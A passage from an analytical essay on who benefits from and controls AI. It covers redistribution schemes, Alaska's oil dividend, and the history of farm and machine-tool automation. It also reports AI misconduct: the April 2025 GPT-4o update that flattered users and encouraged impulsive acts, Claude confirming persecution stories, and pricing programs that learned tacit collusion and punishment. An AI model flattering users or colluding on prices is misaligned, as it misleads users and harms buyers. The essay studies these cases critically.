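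The law does protect shareholders, who can go to court when managers steal from the company, and many have done so successfully. But they depend on a state that is willing to enforce their claims. Losing their shares would also hurt them more once they have no wages, whereas people who lose their savings today can still earn a living.

### Who can buy the shares

One participant in the same exchange pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because these companies were private. A better AI adviser would not have helped. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could get direct exposure to xAI, but an American could not do so through an ordinary workplace retirement account.

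Stock-market listings would remove this barrier by letting anyone with savings buy shares. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards a listing and that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was preparing to list too. But by the time a company lists, private investors have already received the gains from its early growth, and a listing doesn't help people without savings. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the Gini coefficient for ownership of listed shares in the United States exceeds 0.9, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything.

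The barrier favoured wealthy people and institutions over everyone else, which is another reason to expect power to concentrate if Davidson's argument holds. It did not favour AI over people, since AI systems could not buy the shares either.

### If AI systems could own property

Davidson's argument depends on AI systems owning nothing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he also considers what would happen if they earned wages and kept them. Developers can make more copies of an AI whenever they have more computing power, so he expects the copies to compete until each earns barely enough to pay for the computers it runs on, with nothing left to save. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

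Duvenaud was not persuaded. Companies also face fierce competition, yet some reinvest their profits and build a lasting advantage, and AI systems might do the same. Taxing AI systems could also be difficult, because when one buys more chips, a tax inspector may be unable to tell whether it is investing for its owner or pursuing its own aims.

A legal proposal from March 2026 shows how AI systems might come to handle property without anyone intending to make them rich. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want victims to be able to trace harm to whoever is responsible. An AI agent can copy itself, hire other agents and disappear within minutes, so a victim may not know whom to sue. They propose an "algorithmic corporation" that people would own and AI systems would run, and that could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. The owner would give an AI manager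 a digital key, and the manager could issue more limited permissions to other agents, such as the right to spend up to $100. A public register would name the human owner.

The owner would keep formal control, since she could take out all the money and close the corporation. But the AI managers would make decisions without continuous human oversight, so this is the arrangement Berle and Means described, with machines as the managers. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay a successful AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the corporation's assets for its own goals. That salary would be the kind of leak that Millidge's argument depends on. The owner would agree to it because it raised her own income, and a rival who refused might earn less.

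Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that their proposal would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that someone will receive the gains from automation, and that without the corporations they propose, it may well be a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax the corporations and voters could bar AI from critical sectors. They are right that a registered company is easier to tax than a large group of anonymous agents. Their argument about voters is weaker, because it assumes that elections will still decide policy when AI-run companies hold much of the economy and can lobby.

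Growiec and colleagues describe what could happen if AI systems controlled their own earnings. People and machines would both accumulate capital, and the human share would gradually shrink. Inequality among people might even fall, since the richest people's share would be shrinking too. It would make no difference to a country's residents whether the missing income went to foreigners or to AI systems.

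Millidge would prevent this by not allowing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. He thinks businesses have little reason to build such systems deliberately, but might gradually give AI more autonomy. Developers would have to build AI without long-term aims of its own, and the law would have to stop anyone from building AI that has them.

### Three ways to share the income

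If most people own little and cannot earn wages, governments could spread the income from AI more widely. Growiec and colleagues compare ways of doing so in a mathematical model. They assume that people have avoided an AI takeover. In their most extreme case, AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. A country's disposable income is then

capital income after tax + wages after tax + income from AI services after tax + government payments,

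where income from capital and AI counts only if people in the country own them.

As AI replaces people, wages and income from AI software both fall towards zero as a share of total income. Software is easy to copy onto any computer, so computers and robots become the scarce resource, and their owners eventually receive almost all the income.

Under universal basic capital, everyone receives an equal stake in the machines. People cannot sell their stakes, or a few buyers would soon own most of them again. Under a capital tax, the owners keep the machines, but the government takes part of the income from them and pays it out equally as a basic income. A tax on AI services, such as a charge on each unit of text a model processes, could also fund a basic income.

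In a hypothetical country of 100 people, no one earns wages and ten people own all the machines and AI systems. At first, the country's income is $10 million, with $6 million from machines and $4 million from AI services. Later, its income is $100 million, of which $99 million comes from machines. Each scheme takes 40 percent of the income it targets and divides the money equally.

| | Payment per person at first | Payment per person later | Who owns the assets behind the payment |
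|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal basic capital** | $24,000 | $396,000 | All 100 people |
| **Capital tax with basic income** | $24,000 | $396,000 | The original ten owners |
| **AI services tax with basic income** | $16,000 | $4,000 | The original ten owners |

The tax on AI services fails in the long run because it targets income that disappears. Growiec and colleagues think that in the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since a few people own most AI.

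Universal basic capital and the capital tax pay the same amount here, but only if the government keeps raising the basic income in line with capital income. If it froze the payment at $24,000, the payment would fall from 24 percent of the average income to 2.4 percent as incomes grew. A stake in the machines would grow automatically. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases in the basic income, and to move capital abroad or misstate its value.

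*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) also finds that taxing wealth reduces wealth inequality far more than taxing income. In its simulation, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax with a basic income left it almost unchanged. But the results depend on where the owners live. In a country that uses foreign AI, such as the United Kingdom, much of the profit leaves as licence fees, which a tax on AI use largely misses. Foreigners eventually owned about 70 percent of the country's capital in the simulation, even though the profit from AI stayed at a constant share of output. A domestic wealth tax could not reach these foreign owners, although a levy on revenue earned in the country could reach the fees. Wossnig presents these results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not forecasts.

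Neither model covers voting rights. Of the three schemes in the table, only universal basic capital gives people assets, so only it could give them both an income and, if its terms allowed, votes in the companies. If a public fund held the stakes and its managers cast the votes, citizens would be in much the same position as the railroad's small shareholders. If citizens voted directly, their 40 percent could decide a question only when they agreed with one another and some of the other owners joined them. Even then, a special share like that of Anthropic's founders could outvote them.

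People who receive a basic income have no votes in AI companies, but they may still have political votes. They can use these to change the tax rate, regulate the companies or break them up. As long as elections work, this could easily give them more influence than a small shareholding would.

Davidson suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Once people had their investments, nobody would have to vote on redistribution again. But a later government could repeal the law or tax the returns.

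### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tested how secure such a payment is. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, and a law set the amount using average earnings over five years. Everyone gets the same amount, and nobody can sell the right to future payments. But residents have no direct vote on how to invest the money, because trustees appointed by the governor decide that.

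Alaskans strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Then oil prices fell, and the state faced a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment had made no exception for dividends. The dividend therefore has to compete with schools, roads and other spending in each year's budget, regardless of the formula.

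Voters could not easily reverse the cut. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost, but the legislature did not approve the repayment. The dividend has since depended on yearly political bargaining. It reached $3,284 in 2022, including a supplement for energy costs, and fell to $1,000 in 2025, less than half the amount paid ten years earlier.

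Alaska's government cut the dividend partly to pay for services that the same residents used, so it was not neglecting people it no longer needed. Residents could also still work and vote. This makes the case more worrying for a society that lives on income from AI, because a popular payment shrank even under these favourable conditions. Alaska's constitution protected the fund much better than it protected anyone's income from it. A country that wanted a more secure AI dividend could write the payment into its constitution, though that would make the dividend harder to cut in a real emergency.

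Company directors can cut dividends too, but a disappointed shareholder can sell her shares and invest elsewhere. Alaskans cannot sell their claim on the Alaska Permanent Fund, and holders of universal basic capital could not sell their stakes either. The ban on selling stops rich people from buying up everyone's stakes, but it also means that citizens who dislike how others manage those stakes can do little except vote.

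## Whether a system's design can be separated from its owner's interests

If a country shared out the ownership of its AI companies, the AI might behave exactly as before, or the new owners might want a different kind of AI. Which is more likely depends on how closely a system's design follows its owner's interests. In their August 2026 essay, Sanders and Schneier treat the two as largely separable. They accept that capitalism shapes technology and technology shapes markets, but argue that societies face independent choices about each.

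Two things can be chosen separately even if they influence each other. A city can widen a road and lower its speed limit, even though people tend to drive faster on wide roads. To refute Sanders and Schneier, an opponent would have to show that owners' interests leave little room for a different design, or that a different design would achieve little under the same owners.

### Technology problems and capitalism problems

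Sanders and Schneier call it a technological problem when AI lacks context, mixes up facts or falls for simple tricks. They attribute other problems to capitalism, including who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity, and whether developers take content and revenue from publishers. Their example of a doctor's AI assistant belongs in the second group, because the same software could serve either the doctor or the practice's managers.

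But the example assumes that the software would be the same whatever its buyers wanted, which is the point in dispute. A developer that sells to practice managers has good reason to build what managers will pay for. An assistant meant to give a doctor time to listen might only take notes. One meant to let her see five times as many patients might have to question the patients itself, draft diagnoses and push her to approve them quickly. The managers' incentives would then have shaped the product before any practice bought it.

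Sanders and Schneier's best example of another way to develop AI is Apertus, a model developed by Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres. They say its developers used only data licensed for AI and trained the model on existing, hydropowered public computers. The developers' incentive was to produce a public good rather than a profit.

Apertus shows that public institutions can build a model. It is weaker evidence that design and ownership are separate choices, because its public developers also chose different data and a different source of electricity, which suggests, if anything, that design follows ownership. Sanders and Schneier give no evidence on whether Apertus is more honest with its users than commercial models.

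Flattery is harder to classify. Sanders and Schneier list it among the technological problems, yet they write that developers choose to train models that please users in this way. If they do so because pleased users come back, flattery is a capitalism problem too. Engineers would have to fix it, but that doesn't make it purely technological, just as the need for chemists to reformulate leaded petrol didn't make it purely a chemistry problem.

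Whether the problem is classed as technical or political-economic affects which remedies look sensible. Sanders and Schneier object that government screening of advanced models addresses the technology and neglects the social problems behind it. But a law that kept assistants that flatter users off the market would address both, since it would require a different design and remove the profit from the old one.

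### The tomato harvester

Some historians and philosophers of technology reject the idea that machines are neutral until somebody uses them. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, saw a useful corrective in the maxim that the social system around a technology matters, rather than the technology itself. But he objected that, taken literally, the maxim would mean that technical things do not matter at all.

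One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut the plants, shook the fruit loose and loaded it in a single pass, whereas farmworkers had picked each field by hand three or four times. Because the machine handled the fruit roughly, the researchers also bred harder, less tasty tomatoes. The harvester saved about $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so a grower needed to harvest some 7,000 to 10,000 tons to earn back its price, assuming the saving doesn't already account for it.

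Small growers could not do this. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although output rose. By the late 1970s the harvester had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

Winner thinks public agricultural research had favoured large agribusiness for decades, so its successes regularly helped some people and harmed others without anyone intending the harm. Two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the inventors had no wish to help large farms take over the industry. A group representing farmworkers sued the university for spending tax money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that the group's argument would rule out all research with any practical use.

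The developers of the harvester worked for a public university, as some of the developers of Apertus do. They still did not build a machine for small farms, because large growers could use their work most easily. A public AI laboratory that judged its success by how many businesses adopted its models could likewise come to favor the businesses that could use them most easily.

Supporters of the harvester dispute how much harm it did. UC Davis' *UC Tomato Harvester Designated Historic Landmark* quotes an engineer who says the machine cut harvesting costs by nearly half, and that the resulting growth created more jobs in field work, transport and processing than the machine displaced. The university is defending its own invention, and even if the claim is right, new jobs in canneries did not restore the influence of growers who had left the business.

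Law also affected the timing. The Bracero programme, which had supplied farms with labourers from Mexico, ended by 1964, and Miyao and Hartsough (2010) report that its end hastened mechanization. The same machine might have spread more slowly if growers had still had those workers.

Many of the farms might have survived if the same university had developed a smaller, cheaper harvester, or if growers had jointly bought and shared the large ones. Neither change would have kept the pickers' jobs, because both kinds of machine would have replaced them. The pickers needed other protections, such as a right to compensation or a say in whether the university developed the harvester at all.

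Winner's most famous example is less reliable. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls this story counterfactual and traces it to a biography that relied on two interviews, one of them almost half a century after the event. He considers it the only immediately plausible case Winner gives of someone building a political intention into an object. His criticism weakens the claim that designers deliberately build politics into objects, but it has little effect on the harvester example, which doesn't depend on such an intention.

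### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Better evidence that owners choose designs to gain control comes from the history of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating them. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape then produced identical parts. In numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a few years later, a programmer in an office converted the drawing of a part into coded instructions, so the tape no longer depended on a machinist's skill.

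Numerical control prevailed over record-playback, which never reached small firms. Noble interviewed the engineers and concluded that managers disliked record-playback partly because it left machinists in charge. After a demonstration, one visitor asked for something that would "do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer at General Electric told Noble that machinists still controlled speed and output under record-playback, while numerical control gave management firm control of the process.

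Noble concedes that managers' desire for control was not the only reason numerical control was adopted over record-playback. Record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts that the US Air Force wanted, and numerical control promised larger savings on tooling and labour. The Air Force also spent at least 62 million dollars on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. Noble says he emphasizes the desire for control because other histories usually leave it out. His evidence shows that this desire mattered, but not that it would have been enough without the subsidy.

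The subsidy also complicates the contrast between public and private owners. Taxpayers financed the design that took control away from machinists because the military wanted complicated parts and interchangeable programs and cared little about cost.

Managers got less control than they had hoped. The new machines broke down and their programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed skilled operators who could intervene. Operators used this freedom to slow the work down, and in some shops Noble found the speed dials set uniformly at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent. Others locked the dials and then had trouble getting usable parts.

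Noble's most useful comparison is between two factories that were about the same size, made similar products, and had the same types of computerized machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited the programs, sometimes changing their whole structure. A programmer there said he did not mind, because the operator knew best how to make the part.

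Noble gives most of the credit to the union rather than to state ownership. In 1971 Norway's metalworkers hired a government research centre to study the new technology for them, without management taking part. They later won agreements that gave them a say in decisions about it. At Kongsberg a "data shop steward" examined every proposed system for features that could monitor individual workers, and a colleague checked that the steward had not begun to think like management. Noble says this arrangement was unusual even in Norway, where other factories presumably had the same law and a similar culture.

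Two factories cannot prove much, but the comparison supports Sanders and Schneier in one respect. Workers using the same kind of machine had very different amounts of influence, so the design did not determine how much they had. The earlier choice between record-playback and numerical control supports Sanders and Schneier's opponents. General Electric had built a design that kept machinists in control, but its customers' managers rejected it for that reason. A better design was technically available under the same owners, but somebody would have had to make those owners want it or force them to accept it.

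Critics thought Noble had studied the wrong factories. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, wrote that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where an experienced machinist still ran the process. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book on the subject, replied that, according to a 1983 survey, 60 percent of the equipment was in plants with more than 100 employees. Fallows was still unconvinced by Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. Kuttner's workshops are further evidence that the machine itself did not determine who controlled it.

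Later research on employment is consistent with this. Boustan (2022) finds that American industries more exposed to computerized machine tools increased total employment, although less-educated workers lost jobs. The gains were strongest in unionized jobs. Employment is a poor measure of control over the work, but the result suggests institutions can affect who benefits from a given technology.

### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

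Machine tools took decades to spread, whereas an AI company can change its assistant's behaviour for all users in a day. OpenAI did this by accident in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

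OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

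A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings have weight w, the total scores are

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once w, the weight given to pleasing people, exceeds one third. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer leads by 7.1 to 6.9, and at 0.4 it trails by 6.8 to 7.2. Choosing w is a technical task, but whoever chooses it also decides how much pleasing people may count against telling them the truth.

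Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their worries were mainly about tone and style. None of the tests required for a launch measured flattery, so OpenAI had to weigh favourable results against a few people's unease, and it decided to launch.

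The update reached users on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It then promised to test for flattery and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users' ratings were good.

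The withdrawal comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the model changed while OpenAI's owners, customers and sources of revenue stayed the same over those few days. Replacing the model restored more balanced answers, so a change of design was enough to remove the sudden increase in flattery. It did not remove flattery altogether. Sanders and Schneier wrote in 2026 that the major models flatter people far more than humans do.

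This quick correction may also be a poor guide to less obvious cases. The April version flattered people so heavily that it embarrassed OpenAI and gave it a commercial reason to withdraw the update. The company would have had no such reason to withdraw a version that flattered users only slightly more and made them a little more loyal.

It is less clear whether a different owner would have avoided the mistake. OpenAI describes the launch as a misreading of the evidence and does not discuss revenue, but a company would probably write the same account even if revenue had played a part. A public service might have made the same decision, because governments also like evidence that people are satisfied with their services. How a developer is paid could matter more than who owns it. If a hospital paid for an assistant by the number of correct diagnoses, for example, the developer would have little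 reason to care about thumbs-up ratings from patients.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Flattery can harm users as well as waste their time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might leave people with less control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

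They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigator is not disempowered.

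The study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a single conversation rarely reveals what a person values or does afterwards. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ones on a four-level scale.

| | Share of conversations |
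|---|---|
| **Severe potential to distort beliefs** | 0.076% |
| **Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold** | 0.048% |
| **Signs of actions that did not fit the user's values** | 0.018% |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 percent had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent in software development. Severe cases are rare, but for a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 of them daily.

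Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing too readily, and rarely by making things up. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word, and some of those users regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend by classifying more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was too gradual for their release alone to explain it. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

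Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or made value judgments in ways that did not fit their own values. Those signs often included expressions of regret.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard preference model, the software that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not make the chosen ones much more or less disempowering. The model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, which raw user ratings might have led it to do, but it sometimes picked them when better ones were available.

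This suggests that Anthropic could reduce the problem without changing its owners, by training a preference model to penalize disempowering answers. The study provides much less evidence about the effect of ownership, because it covers only one company. Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against humanity's long-term benefit did not prevent these conversations, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so others can compare assistants from different companies.

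Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment in individuals, whereas structural disempowerment concerns society as a whole. They note that the structural kind could occur with or without the individual kind. Bad relationship advice to a few thousand people does not amount to a loss of political influence, but the two kinds would connect if people came to rely on such assistants for their votes, petitions and public comments, as the resident with the forest did.

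### If people like being flattered

OpenAI's A/B test and the ratings of Claude both suggest a third explanation for flattery, which is that it comes from users. If people reward an assistant for agreeing with them, any owner that tries to please them will tend to produce one that agrees. If a city offered its residents a free, honest assistant, they might leave it for a commercial one that praises their business plans. The city could then imitate its rival, accept a small audience or restrict what the rival may sell. Changing who owns one assistant would achieve little while pressure from rival firms remained.

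The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The people who click a rating button are not typical users, and Claude's users rated whole conversations without seeing a more independent answer for comparison. The A/B test compared two versions, but it measured whether people liked the new one over a short period, and OpenAI later concluded that it lacked the right measures to detect flattery.

Short-term approval is also only one kind of preference. Someone may enjoy hearing that she was right in a quarrel and wish a month later that the assistant had told her to apologize. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cheng and co-authors in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. They also cite two randomized trials in which continued use of AI did not discernibly improve long-term well-being, so people may readily follow an assistant's advice without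 being better off for it.

An owner could ask people later whether the advice had helped, and train the model on their answers. User ratings of Claude suggest where this would work. People who regretted messages they had sent already gave low ratings, so delayed feedback would probably discourage such messages. People who had come to believe in a conspiracy gave favorable ratings and might still do so a year later, so someone else would have to judge the answers they received. User feedback also leaves out other people affected by the advice, such as the other person in a quarrel.

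Delayed feedback is a design remedy, but whether a company adopts it depends on what the company gains. It costs more to collect than clicks do, and a model trained on it might keep fewer users. A public owner could more easily accept these drawbacks if its funding did not depend on the number of users. The two remedies would then support each other, because an owner with secure funding could risk displeasing people and use the delayed feedback to judge when to do so.

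### Who decides what counts as a good answer

Even a successful design fix could add to the owner's power. To stop an assistant from flattering people, a company must decide when agreement is flattery and when the user is right. This is easy if the user has made an arithmetic mistake, but much harder if she wants to leave her husband or believes her government is corrupt.

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that alignment methods let a few companies decide which views a model repeats and which it suppresses. A model learns from an enormous range of human writing, and the company then narrows what the model will say to fit the company's idea of "helpful" and "harmful". On this view, successful alignment can make a model serve its owner's interests. Peter and Devlin would keep alignment, since some moderation is needed to keep out abuse, but they want communities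 to shape models for particular uses, with room for disagreement. They accept that this cannot replace wider social change.

The case for giving users more control over an assistant is strongest where people's values differ. It is weaker for persecution stories like those Claude confirmed, because a community could share the false belief and ask for a model that supported it. More user control would then make the distortion worse.

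Consulting the public also does not give it control. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its models should follow. Peter and Devlin report that the company acknowledged little overlap with its own principles, and then adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. The participants could suggest a different design but could not require it. Kongsberg's machinists were in a stronger position because their union had an agreement with the factory's managers and its members could stop work.

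## Outcomes that no designer or owner chose

Factory managers who agree with a union to keep people in charge of the machines may lose orders to a rival that made no such promise. This is a competition trap, in which each party gains by taking a step that leaves them all worse off if they all take it. Kulveit and colleagues use such traps to explain why nobody stops gradual disempowerment.

### Two lenders and human review

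Suppose two lenders use AI to decide who gets a loan, and each would normally earn $50 million a year. Employing people to review the AI's decisions costs a lender $10 million. If only one of them keeps review, it answers applicants more slowly and loses $10 million of business to the other. Whenever a lender drops review, its uncaught mistakes put people off borrowing from anyone, which costs each lender $8 million.

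If both keep review, each earns $40 million. If one drops it, that lender earns $52 million and the other only $22 million. If both drop it, each earns $34 million. Whatever its rival does, a lender gains by dropping review. It saves 10 on staff, ends up with 10 more business than it would otherwise have had, and loses 8 through its own mistakes:

10 + 10 − 8 = 12.

Both lenders therefore drop review and end up $6 million poorer than if both had kept it. More generally, if review costs c, slowness costs s and each lender's mistakes cost both lenders d apiece, dropping review pays whenever c + s > d. When both drop it, they end up worse off if 2d > c.

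Three remedies change the result, shown here in millions of dollars.

| | Both keep review | Only one drops it | Both drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 40 each | 52 for the one that drops it, 22 for the other | 34 each |
| **Fast, cheap review** | 48 each | 46 for the one that drops it, 36 for the other | 34 each |
| **Same two people own half of each lender** | 40 per owner | 37 per owner | 34 per owner |
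| **Penalty of 15 for dropping review** | 40 each | 37 for the one that drops it, 22 for the other | 19 each |

The design remedy in the table cuts the cost of review from 10 to 2 and the business lost through slowness from 10 to 4. A lender that drops review then loses 2, so both lenders keep it. Cutting only the cost of review would not have been enough. Even if review were free, a lender would gain 2 by dropping it, because its rival would otherwise be faster. This supports Krueger's worry about organizations that wait for people to decide.

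Shared ownership works only if the same people own both lenders, because business that moves from one to the other then leaves them no richer. If each lender belonged to its own staff, both cooperatives would still gain 12 by dropping review. A common owner also has less reason to compete for borrowers, so it might keep the reviewers and raise interest rates.

The penalty works if the regulator can enforce it. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $24 million. A foreign lender outside the regulator's reach could still drop review and leave its law-abiding rival with $22 million.

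The lenders might also both keep review without any remedy if they compete year after year. A lender that drops review gains 12 in the first year. If its rival responds by dropping review for good, the first lender loses 6 in every later year and is worse off overall after more than two later years. But this deters a lender only if the rival would notice and both care about later years. An AI company that expects the next model to decide who wins the market has little reason to care about later years.

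These figures include only the lenders' profits. If the mistakes harmed rejected applicants but cost the lenders nothing, both lenders would earn 50 without review and 40 with it, so they would want to drop it, as would a common owner. Shared ownership protects the applicants only if they are among the owners or the owners care about them.

### Whether competition is a separate cause

Competition changes what owners gain from AI, so supporters of the political-economic account could reasonably count competition as part of their account. But a kinder owner of one lender would face the same choice between 22 and 34 once its rival had dropped review. Faithful AI wouldn't help either, since it would carry out the order to drop review. By Woodward's test, replacing the owner or the software might not change the outcome, but changing the rules for both firms would change it a great deal.

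It is therefore clearer to treat competition as a separate cause. The distinction matters less to a government choosing a remedy, because laws and shared ownership are institutional remedies that act directly on competition. The government's main mistake would be to expect that changing the owner of one company would be enough.

If interaction between AI systems can do harm by itself, an experiment should be able to change the result without changing any of the systems. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes close to doing this. Nine AI agents in each group made requests, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. All the agents saw the same record of past results. In some groups every agent also received the same number, while in others each received a different one. The full set of prompts was the same in both conditions,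 and only the assignment of agents to groups differed.

Groups of the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when the agents had different numbers, but only 5.12 when they had a common one. Gemini's averages were 7.25 and 5.50. The total share of requests for one of the options hardly changed, but agents with a common number more often requested the same thing at the same time. The effect did not appear in Haiku, which chose that option in every condition. Nobody could have predicted from one agent's prompt and answer which groups would do badly.

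### Programs that keep prices high

Price competition is also a competition trap for sellers. Each gains by undercutting the others, but all earn less once everyone does. Buyers benefit from the lower prices, so they lose if sellers stop undercutting each other.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. After each period, it updated one estimate:

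new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α controls how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. With 15 possible prices, each program had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates to learn. It began by choosing prices at random and experimented less as time went on. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

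The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers would. Calvano and colleagues found that profits rose 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. If each seller would earn $100 under competition and $200 under a monopoly, each program would have earned between $170 and $190. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and both gradually returned to the old level. When the programs were set to give much less weight to future profit, which made punishment less of a deterrent, profits rose only 16 percent of the way.

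The main weakness is that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods. A shop that changed its prices every minute would take more than a year and a half to get through that many, and few firms would tolerate experimenting for that long.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but stations did not announce when they adopted it. So Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article of the same name, explain that the researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed within four weeks. The measures included how often the station changed its prices and how fast it responded to rivals. About a fifth of stations met this test.

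A station might buy software because its profits were about to rise anyway, so the study isolated the software's effect using differences in how widely each brand had adopted it. A brand's headquarters may encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to one station's prospects. Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none had. After all had adopted, a station was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

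The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported that margins rose 9 percent overall, and 28 percent where two competing stations both adopted the software. The cause is also uncertain. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted one firm's software. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, margins may have risen because of that shared software, rather than because separate programs learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not see which software a station used.

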